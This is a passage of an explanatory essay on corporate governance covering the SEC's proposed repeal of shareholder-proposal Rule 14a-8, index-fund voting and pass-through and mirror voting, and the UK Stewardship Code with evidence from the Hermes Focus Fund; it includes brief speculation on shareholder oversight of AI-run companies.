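Laurent Bach and Daniel Metzger raised a more basic objection in *How Close Are Close Shareholder Votes?* (2019). If close results were random, about as many proposals should finish just above 50% as just below. In votes from 2003 to 2016, far more finished just below, which means management won most of the close votes. Managers can follow the count before the meeting and lobby large holders who have not voted or might change their minds. Companies where a proposal narrowly failed are therefore more likely than those where one narrowly passed to have managers who were determined to win and knew how to.

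This undermines the comparison. When a proposal narrowly passes, investors may learn that the managers are weak or did not much mind losing, and the share price may respond to that news as well as to the proposal, so the 1.3% figure could be too high or too low. But the objection also supports the view that advisory votes matter, because managers would be unlikely to work so hard to win votes they could safely ignore.

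*Proxy access* lets long-standing shareholders, typically those who have held 3% of the shares for three years, put their own candidates for the board on the company's ballot. The SEC tried to impose it on all listed companies in 2010, but a federal court struck down the requirement the next year because the SEC had analysed the costs poorly. Shareholders then asked for it company by company. New York City's pension funds submitted proposals to 75 companies in November 2014 alone. In *Lobby Day*, a set of talking points against the repeal, McRitchie (2026) says proxy access spread from 6 companies to about 800, and cites a study by SEC staff that found an abnormal return of 0.53% on announcement.

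Shareholders have hardly ever used proxy access. When the fund manager GAMCO tried to use it at National Fuel Gas in 2016, the company objected that GAMCO was seeking to influence control of the company, and GAMCO withdrew its candidate. Proxy access may still make directors more careful, which is how Bebchuk expected shareholders' powers to work. There is good evidence that advisory proposals changed the rules at hundreds of companies, but much less evidence that the new rules changed how those companies behaved.

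### Fewer proposals and more support in 2026

Shareholders submitted about 789 proposals in the 2026 season, down from 951 the year before, according to the Broadridge figures that Randall reports. The number of environmental and social proposals that reached a vote fell by 47%. Average support nevertheless rose by 3.6 percentage points, to 27.9%.

This could happen without a single shareholder changing their mind. Suppose that in one year shareholders vote on 100 governance proposals, which average 35% support, and 100 environmental and social ones, which average 15%. The overall average is 25%. The next year they vote on 90 governance proposals and 53 environmental and social ones, and support for each kind stays the same. The average becomes

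$$\frac{90 \times 35\% + 53 \times 15\%}{143} \approx 27.6\%$$

These figures are invented, apart from the 47% fall, but they show how far a change in the mix alone can move the average. The remaining proposals of each kind may also be stronger on average if sponsors drop their weakest ones first. Both individuals and institutions gave more support in 2026, but a change in the mix would also produce that result. The split between governance and other topics cannot explain all of the movement. Average support for proposals on disclosing political spending reached a record 42%, although no environmental proposal won a majority in either year.

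The decline seems to have come from sponsors submitting fewer proposals, not from companies excluding more. In November 2025 the SEC's staff stopped answering most company requests to exclude a proposal. Companies then excluded fewer proposals, and sponsors sued more often over the ones they did exclude, according to *Considerations for Shareholder Proposals in a Post-Rule 14a-8 World* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2026). Without a letter from the staff, a company that excludes a proposal is more likely to have to defend itself in court. Sponsors may have submitted fewer proposals because they expected less sympathy from regulators or, after Exxon's lawsuit against Arjuna, worried about legal costs.

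### What shareholders have asked about AI

Proposals about AI became common in the 2024 season, and support varied with what they asked for. Proposals from the AFL-CIO, the American federation of trade unions, asked companies to report on how they use AI and what ethical guidelines they follow. These won 37.5% at Apple and 43.3% at Netflix in 2024. A request that Microsoft report on the risk of AI spreading misinformation won 21.2% in December 2023, and one about how it obtains AI training data won about 36% a year later. At Amazon, a proposal for a new board committee to oversee AI won about 10%. Investors seem readier to ask for information than to tell a board how to organise itself, though these are a handful of votes at very different companies. At companies such as Meta, the founder's extra votes also hold the totals down.

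Owners of an AI-run company would have even more reason to ask for information. A proposal could request a summary of the AI manager's decision log or an outside test of the model. The board could refuse. If it agreed to provide a summary, the AI manager might well write it, so an outside test would be more useful to shareholders.

AI could also make proposals almost effortless to write. Rule 14a-8 already limits their number to some extent, because it requires sponsors to have held shares for a minimum period and allows each sponsor only one proposal per meeting. But shareholders can instead raise business at a meeting under a company's own bylaws, which typically have no such limits. Jones Day points out that somebody with one share could in theory submit any number of proposals that way.

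### The SEC's case for repeal

The SEC's main argument for repeal is that it lacks the authority to impose the rule. Section 14(a) of the Securities Exchange Act of 1934 lets it regulate how companies and others ask shareholders for proxies. In *Statement on Proposals to Rescind Rule 14a-8, Amend Rule 14a-4*, Atkins (2026) argues that Congress never authorised the SEC to decide which matters shareholders may vote on, so that decision belongs to the states. He adds that states now compete to attract companies, which would give them a reason to design sensible rules of their own.

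Both sides have a serious legal case. In 1990 a federal appeals court struck down an SEC rule against unequal voting rights because the rule went beyond disclosure and procedure and regulated how power is divided among shareholders. But Rule 14a-8 already lets companies exclude proposals on matters that state law does not let shareholders decide, and the court in *Transamerica* found that the SEC had not exceeded its power with that arrangement. Since 2024 federal courts have not had to defer to an agency's reading of an unclear statute, so a judge would not have to accept either the SEC's old view or its new one.

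The SEC also argues that the rule has worked badly. Its fact sheet, *Rescission of Rule 14a-8 and Amendments to Rule 14a-4(c)* (2026), says that many of the original justifications have not held up and that the federal rule has kept states from developing their own law. WilmerHale's *SEC Proposes Rescission of Shareholder Proposal Rule and Other Proxy Modernization Amendments* (2026) reports that many observers criticize the staff's rulings for having become, in effect, a body of federal common law. Malinconico, writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, adds that repeal would end the swings in policy between administrations. In one such swing, the SEC proposed in 2022, under its previous chairman, to narrow three of the grounds for excluding proposals, then withdrew that plan in June 2025, as Marcus, Tropp and colleagues (2025) report in *SEC Withdraws Gensler-Era Shareholder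 Proposal Rule*.

Atkins had first suggested a narrower approach than repeal. In *Keynote Address by Chair Atkins on Revitalizing Public Company Appeal* (2025), he questioned whether companies have to include advisory proposals at all, which depends partly on state law. No company used this argument to exclude a proposal in the 2026 season, according to *Rule 14a-8 in the Spotlight* (2026).

According to McRitchie, the SEC estimates that repeal would save about $39.6 million a year, or roughly $49,000 per proposal. McRitchie objects that the SEC put no dollar value on any benefit. The objection is strong, because a 0.4% gain at a single $10 billion company would cover the whole annual cost. But the close-vote study measured governance proposals with about 50% support, and the average proposal gets little more than half of that. The study offers no evidence that the unpopular ones are worth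 $49,000 each.

The Council of Institutional Investors (CII), which represents pension funds and other large investors, defends the less popular proposals on different grounds. It says in *Shareholder proposals rule 14a-8* that even a vote with limited support informs the board, and that companies settle many proposals in private before a vote. It calls the process a "pressure-release valve" for investors who cannot sell their shares. Without it, some might vote against directors instead. Boards would probably prefer to face proposals, but the Exxon investigation shows that the large fund managers have reasons to be careful about challenging directors.

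### What would replace the rule

No American state requires boards to include shareholder proposals in company documents, according to the Pulitzer Center's *U.S. Regulator Proposes Another Blow to Corporate Transparency*. Repeal would leave the decision largely to companies until states acted. Webb and Gambetta (2026), in *SEC shareholder proposal changes*, report warnings of a "race to bottom" among states. Texas, where Exxon's shareholders agreed to move their company, gives some support to that fear. A 2025 law there lets listed companies with close ties to the state require a proposal's sponsor to own either $1 million of stock, which is 500 times the lowest federal threshold, or 3% of the shares, and to solicit holders of at least 67% of the votes.

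Shareholders could still send out their own proxy materials, which has become cheap. In 2024 the AFL-CIO did this to put five proposals to shareholders of the mining company Warrior Met Coal, for a reported $15,000 in solicitation costs, according to Jones Day. The SEC expects more such campaigns if it repeals the rule, and it proposes changing Rule 14a-4(c) to give companies more power to respond.

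Under current rules, a company that leaves a shareholder's proposal off its proxy card cannot vote the proxies it collects on that proposal if the shareholder gave notice in time and solicited enough of the votes. If holders of 80 million shares returned the company's card and holders of 10 million returned the shareholder's own card, all in favour, the proposal could pass by 10 million votes to none. To avoid this, companies often put such proposals on their own cards, where shareholders can vote against them.

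Under the amendment, the company could leave the proposal off its card and still vote those 80 million shares against it. It would have to describe the proposal briefly, say how it intends to vote, refer to this on the card and provide a box that shareholders can tick to withhold their votes. Ticking the box would not count as a vote in favour, so if holders of 4 million shares ticked it, the proposal would lose by 76 million votes to 10 million. The company could use one box for all omitted proposals, in which case a shareholder who liked one and disliked another could not treat them differently. The SEC considered requiring a separate box for each proposal, and reversing the default, but proposed neither.

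Atkins says this gives shareholders more choice, and they currently cannot refuse the company this authority when it has it. But the default favours management, and few small owners are likely to study a box about proposals that the card does not list. Large investors could have software tick the box at almost no cost, so the amendment would probably weaken individuals more than institutions.

The SEC has separately proposed to stop large investors from using its website to publish letters urging other shareholders to vote a certain way. The investors could still publish the letters elsewhere.

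Comments on the repeal closed on 20 November 2026. The SEC had not taken a final vote by 1 December, and McRitchie thinks one could come before the 2027 season. Experts cited by Webb and Gambetta say a lawsuit could pause a repeal. Companies must still follow Rule 14a-8 for now, but Deloitte's *SEC Releases Updated Statement on Exclusion of Shareholder Proposals Under Rule 14a-8* (2026) reports that since August the SEC's staff have declined to answer any request to exclude a proposal. If a company wrongly leaves out a proposal, the sponsor's main remedy is to sue, which could easily cost more than the $2,000 of shares that entitled the sponsor to submit the proposal.

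## Vanguard and the other index funds: who casts the votes of millions of savers

Engine No. 1 won at Exxon because large index-fund managers supported it, and shareholder proposals are much harder to pass without their support. BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street manage about 20% of the American stock market, according to *The Proxy Voting Choice Revolution* (2026), by Brav, Li and colleagues. They cast around a quarter of the votes at the largest companies because they vote nearly all their shares and many other holders don't. A manager with 20 of a company's 100 shares casts 25% of the votes if only 80 shares are voted.

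Savers bought index funds because they were cheap and diversified, and the funds' managers got the votes that came with the shares. Mercatus Center's *Reforming Index Fund Voting* reports that the three managers together are now the largest investor in nearly 90% of S&P 500 companies. It also quotes a warning from John Bogle, the founder of Vanguard, that "a handful of giant institutional investors" could one day hold voting control of virtually every large American company. Money is still flowing into index funds, which took in twice as much as actively managed funds in 2025, according to the law professor Jonathan Macey in CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Mirror Voting Can Prevent Index Funds From Undermining U.S. Stock Markets* (2026).

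In 2025 Vanguard voted on 190,710 proposals at 13,432 companies worldwide, or about 760 per working day, according to the Society for Corporate Governance's *Vanguard Releases Investment Stewardship Report* (2026). Vanguard supported none of the 241 environmental and social proposals it considered at American companies. Since the start of 2026 it has divided this work between two separate teams, and BlackRock has also split its team, so a manager may no longer vote all its shares the same way.

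### Why an index manager has little reason to monitor

Lucian Bebchuk, who wants shareholders to have more power, doubts that index managers will use it well. In *Index Funds and the Future of Corporate Governance* (2019), he and Scott Hirst argue that these managers earn too little from better-run companies to pay for proper monitoring, because their fees are a tiny fraction of any gain. Competition makes this worse, because savers choose between index funds mainly on cost, and funds that track the same index hold the same companies. If BlackRock spent $1 million on improving a company in the S&P 500, its rivals' S&P 500 funds would gain just as much without paying anything. An active manager that owned more of the company than its rivals did would at least gain more than they did.

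*Mirror Voting* (Hu, Bishop and Partnoy, 2026) repeats Bebchuk and Hirst's estimates of how much the managers put into stewardship. For every $1 billion it has invested in a company, BlackRock devotes fewer than four person-days and $5,000 a year to stewardship there. Vanguard and State Street devote roughly half as much. The managers may also hesitate to offend companies that are their clients, such as those whose retirement plans they run, but researchers disagree about how much this affects votes.

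Others think the incentives are stronger. Marcel Kahan and Edward Rock point out that a manager who has studied a general question, such as whether all directors should stand for election every year, can use the answer at thousands of companies. Jonathan and Katharina Lewellen estimated in 2022 that the average institution earns an extra $129,000 a year in fees when one of its holdings rises by 1%. But part of that comes from new clients attracted by good returns, and an index fund cannot attract clients by beating the index it tracks.

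Kahan and Rock's point suggests that index managers could, with little effort, adopt a rule that every company run by an AI manager must commission an outside test of its AI. Judging whether the AI at one particular company was pursuing a bad strategy would take far more work. AI tools could reduce that work, but rival funds would still benefit from it without contributing.

### Does index ownership improve companies?

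Researchers have tested this using a quirk of two stock indexes. Every year the index company Russell ranks American companies by market value, then puts the largest 1,000 in one index and the next 2,000 in another. Index funds put most of their money into the largest companies in their index. They therefore hold much more of the 1,001st company, the largest in its index, than of the 1,000th, the smallest in its index, even though the two are almost the same size.

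In *Passive Investors, Not Passive Owners* (2016), Ian Appel, Todd Gormley and Donald Keim compared companies on either side of this line from 1998 to 2006. Those with more index ownership had more independent directors, fewer takeover defences and more equal voting rights. They also performed better over the longer term.

Davidson Heath, Daniele Macciocchi, Roni Michaely and Matthew Ringgenberg reached nearly the opposite conclusion in *Do Index Funds Monitor?* (2022). They found that index funds were less likely than active funds to vote against management on contentious questions. By following companies that moved between the two Russell indexes, they also found that index ownership led to less independent boards and a weaker link between executives' pay and results.

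The two studies disagree partly because they make different comparisons. Appel and colleagues compare different companies, so their result depends on those companies being otherwise alike. They may not be, because Russell bases a company's index weight only on the shares available for trading. A founder's large stake therefore lowers the company's weight, and the founder may also shape its board. Appel and colleagues adjust for this, but some of the difference could remain. Heath and colleagues look at how companies change when they switch index, which removes any difference that stays constant. But a company usually switches because its value has risen or fallen sharply, so they need similar companies that did not switch for comparison.

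The studies also address somewhat different questions. Index funds could be easier on management than active funds and still be better monitors than thousands of individuals who never vote. But the two results on board independence conflict directly, and the before-and-after comparison seems more convincing on that point.

Vanguard's recent votes suggest that it rarely objects to management's recommendations. In the funds that Brav and colleagues studied from 2023 to 2025, its votes differed from those recommendations only 0.4% to 1.2% of the time, which is not surprising because most votes are routine. The rate was higher on shareholder proposals about governance, at 10% to 29%.

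### How savers can choose a voting policy

Vanguard began its pass-through voting programme, Investor Choice, in 2023. Savers with a Vanguard account can pick a voting policy through that account. Vanguard (2026) announced in March that those who hold its funds through another broker can pick one on ProxyVote.com, a website run by Broadridge. Vanguard works out what share of each fund belongs to the people who picked each policy, and votes that proportion of the fund's holding in every company as the policy requires. Vanguard's staff decide how to vote the shares of everyone who made no choice.

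Savers have five policies to choose from. These are the choices of those who took part, weighted by how much money they had in the funds, as Vanguard reported in September 2026:

| Policy | How it votes | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company Board-Aligned | As each company's board recommends | 24% | 38% |
| Fund Proxy | As the fund's own policy requires | 35% | 28% |
| Egan-Jones Wealth-Focused | Against environmental and social proposals unless they directly help the company make money | 23% | 22% |
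| Glass Lewis ESG | For more attention to environmental, social and governance risks | 18% | 12% |
| Mirror Voting | In roughly the same proportions as other shareholders | 1% | 1% |

The weighting favours older savers, who typically have more money invested. Among investors under 30, 38.8% chose the Glass Lewis ESG policy, compared with 16.2% of those aged 62 to 80 (Segal 2026, *Vanguard Finds Younger Investors Choose ESG Voting Policy at Twice the Rate*). The ESG policy's share of assets fell in 2026 at least partly because Vanguard added new funds, whose investors are less interested in ESG issues than those in its ESG fund.

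By 31 July 2026, 507,000 investors with $151.3 billion were taking part, up from 82,000 with $9 billion the year before. A large part of this growth came from opening the programme to more people. Eligible assets rose from about $1 trillion to about $4 trillion, helped by the addition of the Vanguard 500 Index Fund, which ThinkAdvisor's *Vanguard Adds $1.4T S&P Funds to Investor Proxy Program* (2025) had announced. Uptake also improved, from about 0.9% of eligible assets to almost 4%. If Vanguard's funds hold 9% of a company and take-up is the same in all of them, savers' choices steer

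$$9\% \times \frac{\$151.3 \text{ billion}}{\$4{,}000 \text{ billion}} \approx 0.34\%$$

of its shares. Even this overstates the change, because 28% of the participating money follows the fund's own policy, which is what would have happened anyway. Another 38% follows the board, with which Vanguard nearly always agrees. The remaining policies account for about 0.12% of the company's shares, or roughly one in 800.

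Uptake is much higher at BlackRock, where clients with $812 billion of the $3.65 trillion eligible, about 22%, direct their votes. Many of them are institutions, such as pension funds, with staff who can think about voting, whereas Vanguard's clients are mostly individuals. Rational apathy probably explains much of the difference in uptake. BlackRock offers institutions 16 voting policies and individuals a smaller menu, and fewer than 5% of the individuals it invited had enrolled. State Street's programme covers $1.9 trillion, or 81% of its index equity assets, and offers 11 policies.

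A saver who picks a voting policy does not decide individual votes. Brav and colleagues found 1,014 votes on directors in which the Glass Lewis ESG policy differed from the firm's standard recommendation. They could trace only 664 of these to the policy's written guidelines. In the other 350, Glass Lewis opposed a director for reasons a saver could not have found in the policy. Employers can also choose a policy for a whole retirement plan, and nearly 80 plan sponsors, with more than a million members between them, now take part in Vanguard's programme.

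Brav and colleagues recounted 132 close votes from 2025, assuming that all savers in Vanguard's index funds would choose voting policies as the early participants had. Fourteen results changed. Some shareholder proposals that Vanguard had opposed would have passed, and some executive pay packages that it had supported would have failed. At Tesla in 2024, by contrast, two shareholder proposals that passed with Vanguard's support would have failed. Full participation would therefore help activists when Vanguard opposes them and hurt them when it supports them. The exact numbers are less certain, because savers' choices have varied so much. In 2023, 45% of participating assets followed the ESG policy, almost four times the proportion in 2026.

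### When voting choice helps savers and when it harms them

One might expect savers to be better off if they can choose, since nobody has to. Malenko and Malenko (2025), in *Voting Choice*, show mathematically why this can be wrong. In their model, a proposal is worth something different to each saver:

$$\text{value to a saver} = \text{common value} + \text{private value}$$

The common value might be the effect on profits, which nobody knows for certain, while the private value might come from a saver's views on climate change. The fund manager has some information about the common value, and each saver either delegates their vote to the manager or votes directly.

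If savers all want the same thing, letting them choose between voting and delegating works well. Those who know little delegate, and those who know more, such as a pension fund with expertise in an industry, vote for themselves, so the vote uses everyone's best information. Compulsory pass-through voting would do worse because it would force uninformed savers to vote. The INDEX Act, a bill reintroduced in Congress in 2025, would move index funds toward the compulsory system.

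The trouble starts when savers want different things. Suppose a fund has 1,000 equal savers, and a proposal is equally likely to add $1 million to their wealth or to take $1 million away. The manager's research gives the right answer 80% of the time. If the manager's vote decides the result, the savers' expected gain is

$$0.5 \times 0.8 \times \$1{,}000{,}000 - 0.5 \times 0.2 \times \$1{,}000{,}000 = \$300{,}000$$

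or $300 each. Now suppose one saver happens to have the deciding vote and would personally value the proposal's passage at $1,000, whatever it does to profits. Voting for it guarantees that $1,000. Delegating gives a 50% chance of it, worth $500, plus the $300 from a better-informed decision. The saver therefore votes directly and gains $200, while the other 999 savers lose $299,700 between them.

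Malenko and Malenko find that the effect of polarisation depends on who becomes polarised. If moderate savers develop stronger views too, many stop delegating, and it can be better for the manager to cast all the votes. If only people with strong views become more extreme, the moderates keep delegating, and letting savers choose whether to delegate can work well. That choice can also lead to too much delegation, because a saver who delegates strengthens the manager's side without considering the savers who disagree with it.

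Research also costs money, so a manager with fewer votes to cast has less reason to do it. Savers then have less reason to delegate their votes, and the cycle continues until the manager does no research at all. A manager might still offer voting choice, even when it harms savers as a group, to keep clients with strong views from leaving.

The damage the model predicts is smaller if the fund manager knows little to begin with, and four days of work a year on a $1 billion holding does not build much expertise. But a company run by AI might be so hard to understand that even a small team with access to its directors would know far more than the savers. Splitting up that team's votes could then do more damage than at an ordinary company.

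### The SEC's permission not to vote

On 1 December 2026 the SEC published *Supplement to Commission Guidance Regarding Proxy Voting Responsibilities of Investment Advisers* (IA-7041), which allows the managers of index funds to stop voting. It applies to passive strategies, which include computer-driven investing as well as index funds. A manager and its client may agree that the manager will not vote, will only vote "abstain", or will vote only on certain matters, such as mergers. The guidance also accepts pass-through voting and mirror voting, in which a fund copies the proportions in which other shareholders vote, as Almazora (2026) reports in *SEC says proxy voting is optional for advisers with passive clients*.

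The SEC had already said in 2019 that managers do not have to accept the authority to vote. The new document explains what this means for index funds and urges managers to reconsider their habits. In a statement that Almazora quotes, Atkins called voting every share "almost an unwritten rule" and said it was "time to break with the status quo".

The manager must disclose the arrangement fully, and the client must give informed consent. But the client is the fund, and the fund's board decides how much voting authority to give the manager. So millions of savers could lose their only representative at company meetings without anyone asking them individually.

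The SEC suggests that voting less might reduce fees and conflicts of interest. The reduction in fees would be tiny. Bebchuk and Hirst estimate that the Big Three spend less than 0.2% of their fee income on stewardship. A saver with $100,000 in a fund that charges 0.03% pays $30 a year, of which less than six cents would go to stewardship at that rate. The argument about conflicts is stronger, especially for a manager that sells services to the companies whose directors it votes on.

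Whether index funds abstain or stay away can decide the result of a vote. Suppose a company has 100 shares and index funds hold 20 of them. The other holders vote 48 in favour of a proposal and 32 against. If the index funds stay away, 60% of the votes are in favour and the proposal passes. If the funds attend and abstain, and the company's rules require a majority of the shares present, the proposal has 48% support and fails.

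Staying away can also leave a meeting without a *quorum*, the minimum number of shares that must be present for its decisions to count. In Delaware this is a majority of the shares unless the company sets a lower figure of at least a third. The guidance cites the September 2026 version of Hu and colleagues' paper, which estimates that about 3% of meetings would lack a quorum without index funds. The June draft estimated about 10% under companies' own quorum rules, and just under 4% if every company required only a third. Companies could respond by lowering their quorums or working harder to collect votes. If a meeting failed, the existing directors would stay, because Delaware directors remain in office until shareholders elect successors.

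### How much would mirror voting change?

Mirror voting avoids most quorum failures, because the fund's shares are present at the meeting. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Mirror Voting* (2026), a summary of the June draft by Hu, Bishop and Partnoy, reports that mirror voting would have changed 12 of nearly 645,000 results between 2005 and 2025, while full abstention would have changed 1,996.

The draft's method made the first number almost certain to be small. Hu and colleagues assumed that index funds had split in the same proportions as everyone at the meeting, instead of using the funds' actual votes. If 55% of all votes were in favour, they counted 55% of the index funds' votes as in favour, then reallocated the funds' votes in the same proportions as the rest, which were also 55% in favour. The 12 changes came only from turning the funds' assumed abstentions into votes for or against.

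In an example from the same draft, index funds cast 2.7 million votes for a director and 0.3 million against, while other shareholders cast 2.8 million for and 4.2 million against. The director wins by 5.5 million votes to 4.5 million. If the index funds voted in the same proportions as the others, the director would lose by 6 million to 4 million.

Hu and colleagues have since refined the method, and *Mirror Voting* says in its revised abstract that mirroring would change "fewer than half a percent" of outcomes, and possibly far fewer. In a sample the size of the June draft's, half a percent would be about 3,200 votes. Mirroring would probably still leave most results unchanged, because most votes are not close, but the claim that it would change almost nothing rested on the earlier method.

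Nathan Atkinson and Jonathan Macey raise a different problem in *Mirroring the Market* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2026). They imagine a company with 100 shares, half of them in an index fund. If only one other share votes, and it votes in favour, the fund casts all 50 of its votes the same way, so a single share produces a majority of the whole company. Real turnout is much higher, but the example shows that mirroring makes the fund's votes depend on which other shareholders vote.

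### Who gains power when index funds step back

Suppose shareholders normally cast 100 votes at a meeting and index funds cast 25 of them. An activist with 6 votes has 6% of the total. If the index funds don't vote, the activist has 6 of 75 votes, or 8%. If the funds split their votes in the same proportions as the other shareholders, 2 of their 25 votes go the activist's way, which also makes 8%. Either way, a founder with 20 votes goes from 20% to nearly 27%. Every other voter's share grows by the same proportion, so those who already have the most votes gain the most percentage points.

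Mirror voting would probably also change how investors behave. Buying shares before a close vote would be more attractive if each share carried some of the index funds' voting power. Hu and colleagues' recount of past votes cannot capture this change. Lund and Talley (2026) examine such strategic effects of mirror voting in *House of Mirrors*.

Management would lose some reliable support in ordinary votes, since index managers usually agree with it, but this would rarely matter because most directors win easily. It could matter a lot in a contest like the one at Exxon, where index managers backed the challengers. Assuming BlackRock's votes went to the three dissidents who won, Karsner would have lost if BlackRock had abstained, and Goff would have won by only about 2 million votes out of more than a billion.

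Individuals' votes would count for more too. Hu and colleagues cite research showing that 76% of the shares individuals vote are voted entirely as management recommends. Exxon's standing instructions could add to that support for management. Proxy advisers might also gain influence, because many of the smaller institutions that would still vote rely on them.

Under these conditions, an activist would find it harder to replace the board of a company run by an AI manager. Engine No. 1 needed to convince a few large fund managers, whose staff had time to meet its candidates. Without them, it would have had to win over hundreds of smaller investors, each with less reason to study the company.

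## The UK Stewardship Code: private dialogue between investors and companies

Large investors also try to influence companies in private, through letters, phone calls and meetings with directors. They call this *engagement*. An investor can show the board that it is unhappy by voting against a director, but in a meeting it can also explain why and hear the answer. Since 2010 Britain has tried to encourage engagement through a voluntary code of good practice for investors, which many other countries have copied.

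### Why Britain wrote a code

The British government had to rescue several banks in 2008, and the banks' large shareholders had done little to restrain them beforehand. Sir David Walker, a veteran banker, reviewed the governance of banks for the government in 2009 and recommended a code for institutional investors. The Financial Reporting Council (FRC), which regulates auditors and maintains Britain's code for company boards, published the investor code in 2010.

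The code had seven principles of one sentence each. Investors who signed were expected to publish a stewardship policy and a policy on conflicts of interest, monitor the companies they owned, and decide in advance when they would escalate a complaint. They were also expected to be willing to act with other investors, publish a voting policy, and report on their work periodically. They could depart from a principle if they explained why. Asset managers did not have to sign, but they had to disclose whether they followed the code or describe their alternative strategy. A revision in 2012 changed little.

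### Kingman's criticism and the regulator's answer

In 2016 the FRC began sorting signatories into tiers based on their published statements, and put only 40 in the top tier. Two years later 200 of the 278 signatories were in it, mostly because they had expanded their statements. Sir John Kingman, then chairman of the insurer Legal & General, reported this in his *Independent Review of the Financial Reporting Council* (2018), written for the government. The FRC hardly checked what investors had achieved, and Kingman concluded that the code was not effective in practice. He recommended that the FRC judge outcomes instead of statements, and that the government seriously consider abolishing the code if it went on producing "boilerplate reporting".

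The FRC responded with a much longer code, which took effect in 2020. Martin Webster of the law firm Pinsent Masons called the proposals "the FRC's last throw of the dice for the Code". The new code had twelve principles for investors and six for firms that serve them, such as proxy advisers. Signatories had to report on their activities and the results, and the FRC could reject applicants. It accepted 125 of the first 189, and the accepted applicants together managed £20 trillion, according to IR Impact's *FRC publishes signatories to new UK Stewardship Code* (2021). By January 2026 there were 291 signatories managing £57.3 trillion, according to the FRC's *Latest signatories announced ahead of transition to UK Stewardship Code 2026* (2026).

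The FRC asked for results from stewardship, but they proved hard to judge. Board Agenda's *Call to reduce burden of UK Stewardship Code* (2024) reported that the FRC had given up on developing a performance measure for stewardship. Investors also complained about the paperwork, and the government was by then pressing regulators to reduce burdens on business.

The current version of the Code took effect on 1 January 2026 and has six principles for investors. It combines engagement, collaboration with other investors and escalation into one principle, because the FRC does not regard the last two as ends in themselves. The 2020 definition of stewardship mentioned "sustainable benefits for the economy, environment and society", which some investors read as a separate goal they had to meet. The FRC's *Feedback statement* (2025) says the new wording removes this misunderstanding. The revision also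 added separate principles for proxy advisers, investment consultants and firms that engage with companies on investors' behalf.

Under *The UK Stewardship Code 2026* (FRC, 2025), a signatory describes its policies, staff and conflicts of interest at least every four years. Every year it reports what it did, with examples of engagement, a link to its voting records and the proportion of its shares it voted. Its governing body must approve the report. The Code sets no minimum number of staff or meetings, and it does not require companies to agree to what investors ask.

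About 70% of signatories wrote shorter reports in the first year, and the average report shrank by 20%. The FRC (2026) counts this as a success and says that reporting on engagement remains strong. But the FRC is judging the reports, and Kingman's complaint was that good reports need not mean good stewardship.

Cheffins and Reddy go further in *The Stewardship Code and Shareholder Engagement* (2026) and argue that the code has reached "the end of the road" as a way to increase engagement. Short principles failed, detailed requirements apparently failed too, and the FRC has now gone back to short principles. They think the underlying problem is that institutions have too little incentive to get involved, and that no reporting rule changes this. Amy Browne, who runs stewardship at the fund manager CCLA, describes the field as "less vocal, more cautious and less ambitious overall" in Investment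 Week's *CCLA's Amy Browne on getting creative with stewardship amid the backlash* (2026).

Japan copied the first British code in 2014, including its seven principles and the freedom to depart from a principle and explain why. The Japanese government had a different aim, which was for investors to press companies to use their capital better and grow faster. Japan's financial regulator publishes a list of the investors who have signed but does not grade their reports as the FRC does. However, one of the Japanese principles asks investors to have the knowledge and resources to discuss a company's business properly. A 2017 revision asked investors to publish their votes company by company, and a 2025 revision asked them to tell a company, on request, how many of its shares they hold.

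### Inside the Hermes Focus Fund

Outsiders seldom see engagement, so it is difficult to tell whether any of these codes increased it. The best inside evidence is in *Returns to Shareholder Activism* (2008), for which Becht, Franks and colleagues obtained the letters, minutes and call records of a British fund. Hermes, a fund manager owned by the British Telecom pension scheme, already held most large British companies through an index fund. In 1998 it set up the Focus Fund to buy more shares in companies that were doing badly and press them to change. The larger stakes meant that Hermes kept more of any gain it produced, and the fund's staff could earn seven-figure bonuses in good years.

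The Focus Fund invested in 41 companies up to the end of 2004 and engaged with 30 of them. Its staff met each company's executives about ten times on average, and 48 times at one company. They also approached other institutional shareholders at more than 80% of the companies. Someone relying only on public information would have missed at least 12 of the 30 engagements.

The fund usually wanted large changes. Becht and colleagues counted some partial cases as halves:

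| Aim | Companies | Achieved |
|---|---|---|
| Sell divisions outside the main business | 28 | 55% |
| Replace the chairman | 18.5 | Over 75% |
| Pay more cash to shareholders | 17 | 65% |
| Replace the chief executive | 14.5 | Over 80% |
| Stop acquisitions in unrelated businesses | 10 | Over 90% |

When a company announced one of the changes the fund had sought, its shares beat the market by an average of 5.3% over seven days. This figure excludes announcements that coincided with other news, such as profit warnings. Restructurings and new chief executives or chairmen produced the largest gains, while new non-executive directors produced none. After fees, the fund returned 8.2% a year, beating the British market by 4.9% a year, and Becht and colleagues attribute about 90% of its returns to engagement.

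Shareholders could back these private conversations with the threat of a vote to remove directors. At the time, holders of 10% of a British company's shares could call a meeting at which a simple majority could remove any director (the threshold is now 5%). Hermes had used this power in 1997, when it and another large shareholder called a meeting of Brazilian Smaller Companies, a poorly performing investment trust, and 97% of the votes cast were for dismissing the entire board. Shareholders called only one such meeting at the 30 companies in the study. American shareholders usually have a much weaker threat, so the same conversations might have achieved less in the United States.

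### Would the companies have changed anyway?

The Focus Fund bought shares only if it thought it could engage successfully and expected the company to be worth at least 20% more. A fund that is good at choosing such companies will see many of them improve even if they ignore it. This *selection problem* affects nearly all research on engagement.

The case of Smith & Nephew, a healthcare group, shows how hard it is to tell whether private dialogue changed a company's decisions. The Hermes fund bought shares in October 1998, met the new chief executive in December and found that his restructuring plans broadly matched its own. The company sold several businesses. In June 2000 it announced further sales and a £415 million payout to shareholders, and its shares beat the market by 21% over eleven days. The fund had pressed for the payout, but the chief executive might have sold the same businesses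 without meeting Hermes.

Becht and colleagues deal with this in two ways. They credit the fund with a change only if the fund had listed it as an aim before investing and then raised it privately with management. They also separate the engagements in which managers agreed with Hermes from those in which they resisted, since managers who opposed a restructuring would probably not have carried it out unprompted. Announcements in the openly confrontational cases still raised share prices by 3.2%, compared with 4.0% where managers cooperated and 6.8% where they gave way grudgingly. I find the gains in the contested cases the most persuasive evidence in the study, although there were few such cases.

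Becht and colleagues compare the fund's success rate of over 80% in replacing chief executives with a turnover of 11% at poorly performing British companies in general, but the difference is much smaller than those figures suggest. The fund sought a new chief executive at only about half of its targets, so the comparable figure is nearer 40%. If the 11% is a yearly rate, about 21% of poorly performing companies would have changed chief executive anyway over two years, roughly how long the fund typically held its shares.

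The choice of fund also introduced selection bias. One of the researchers had been asking for access since 1998, and Hermes agreed in 2004, when it knew that the fund had done well. A fund with poor results would have had less reason to open its files.

### A large manager's 2,152 engagements

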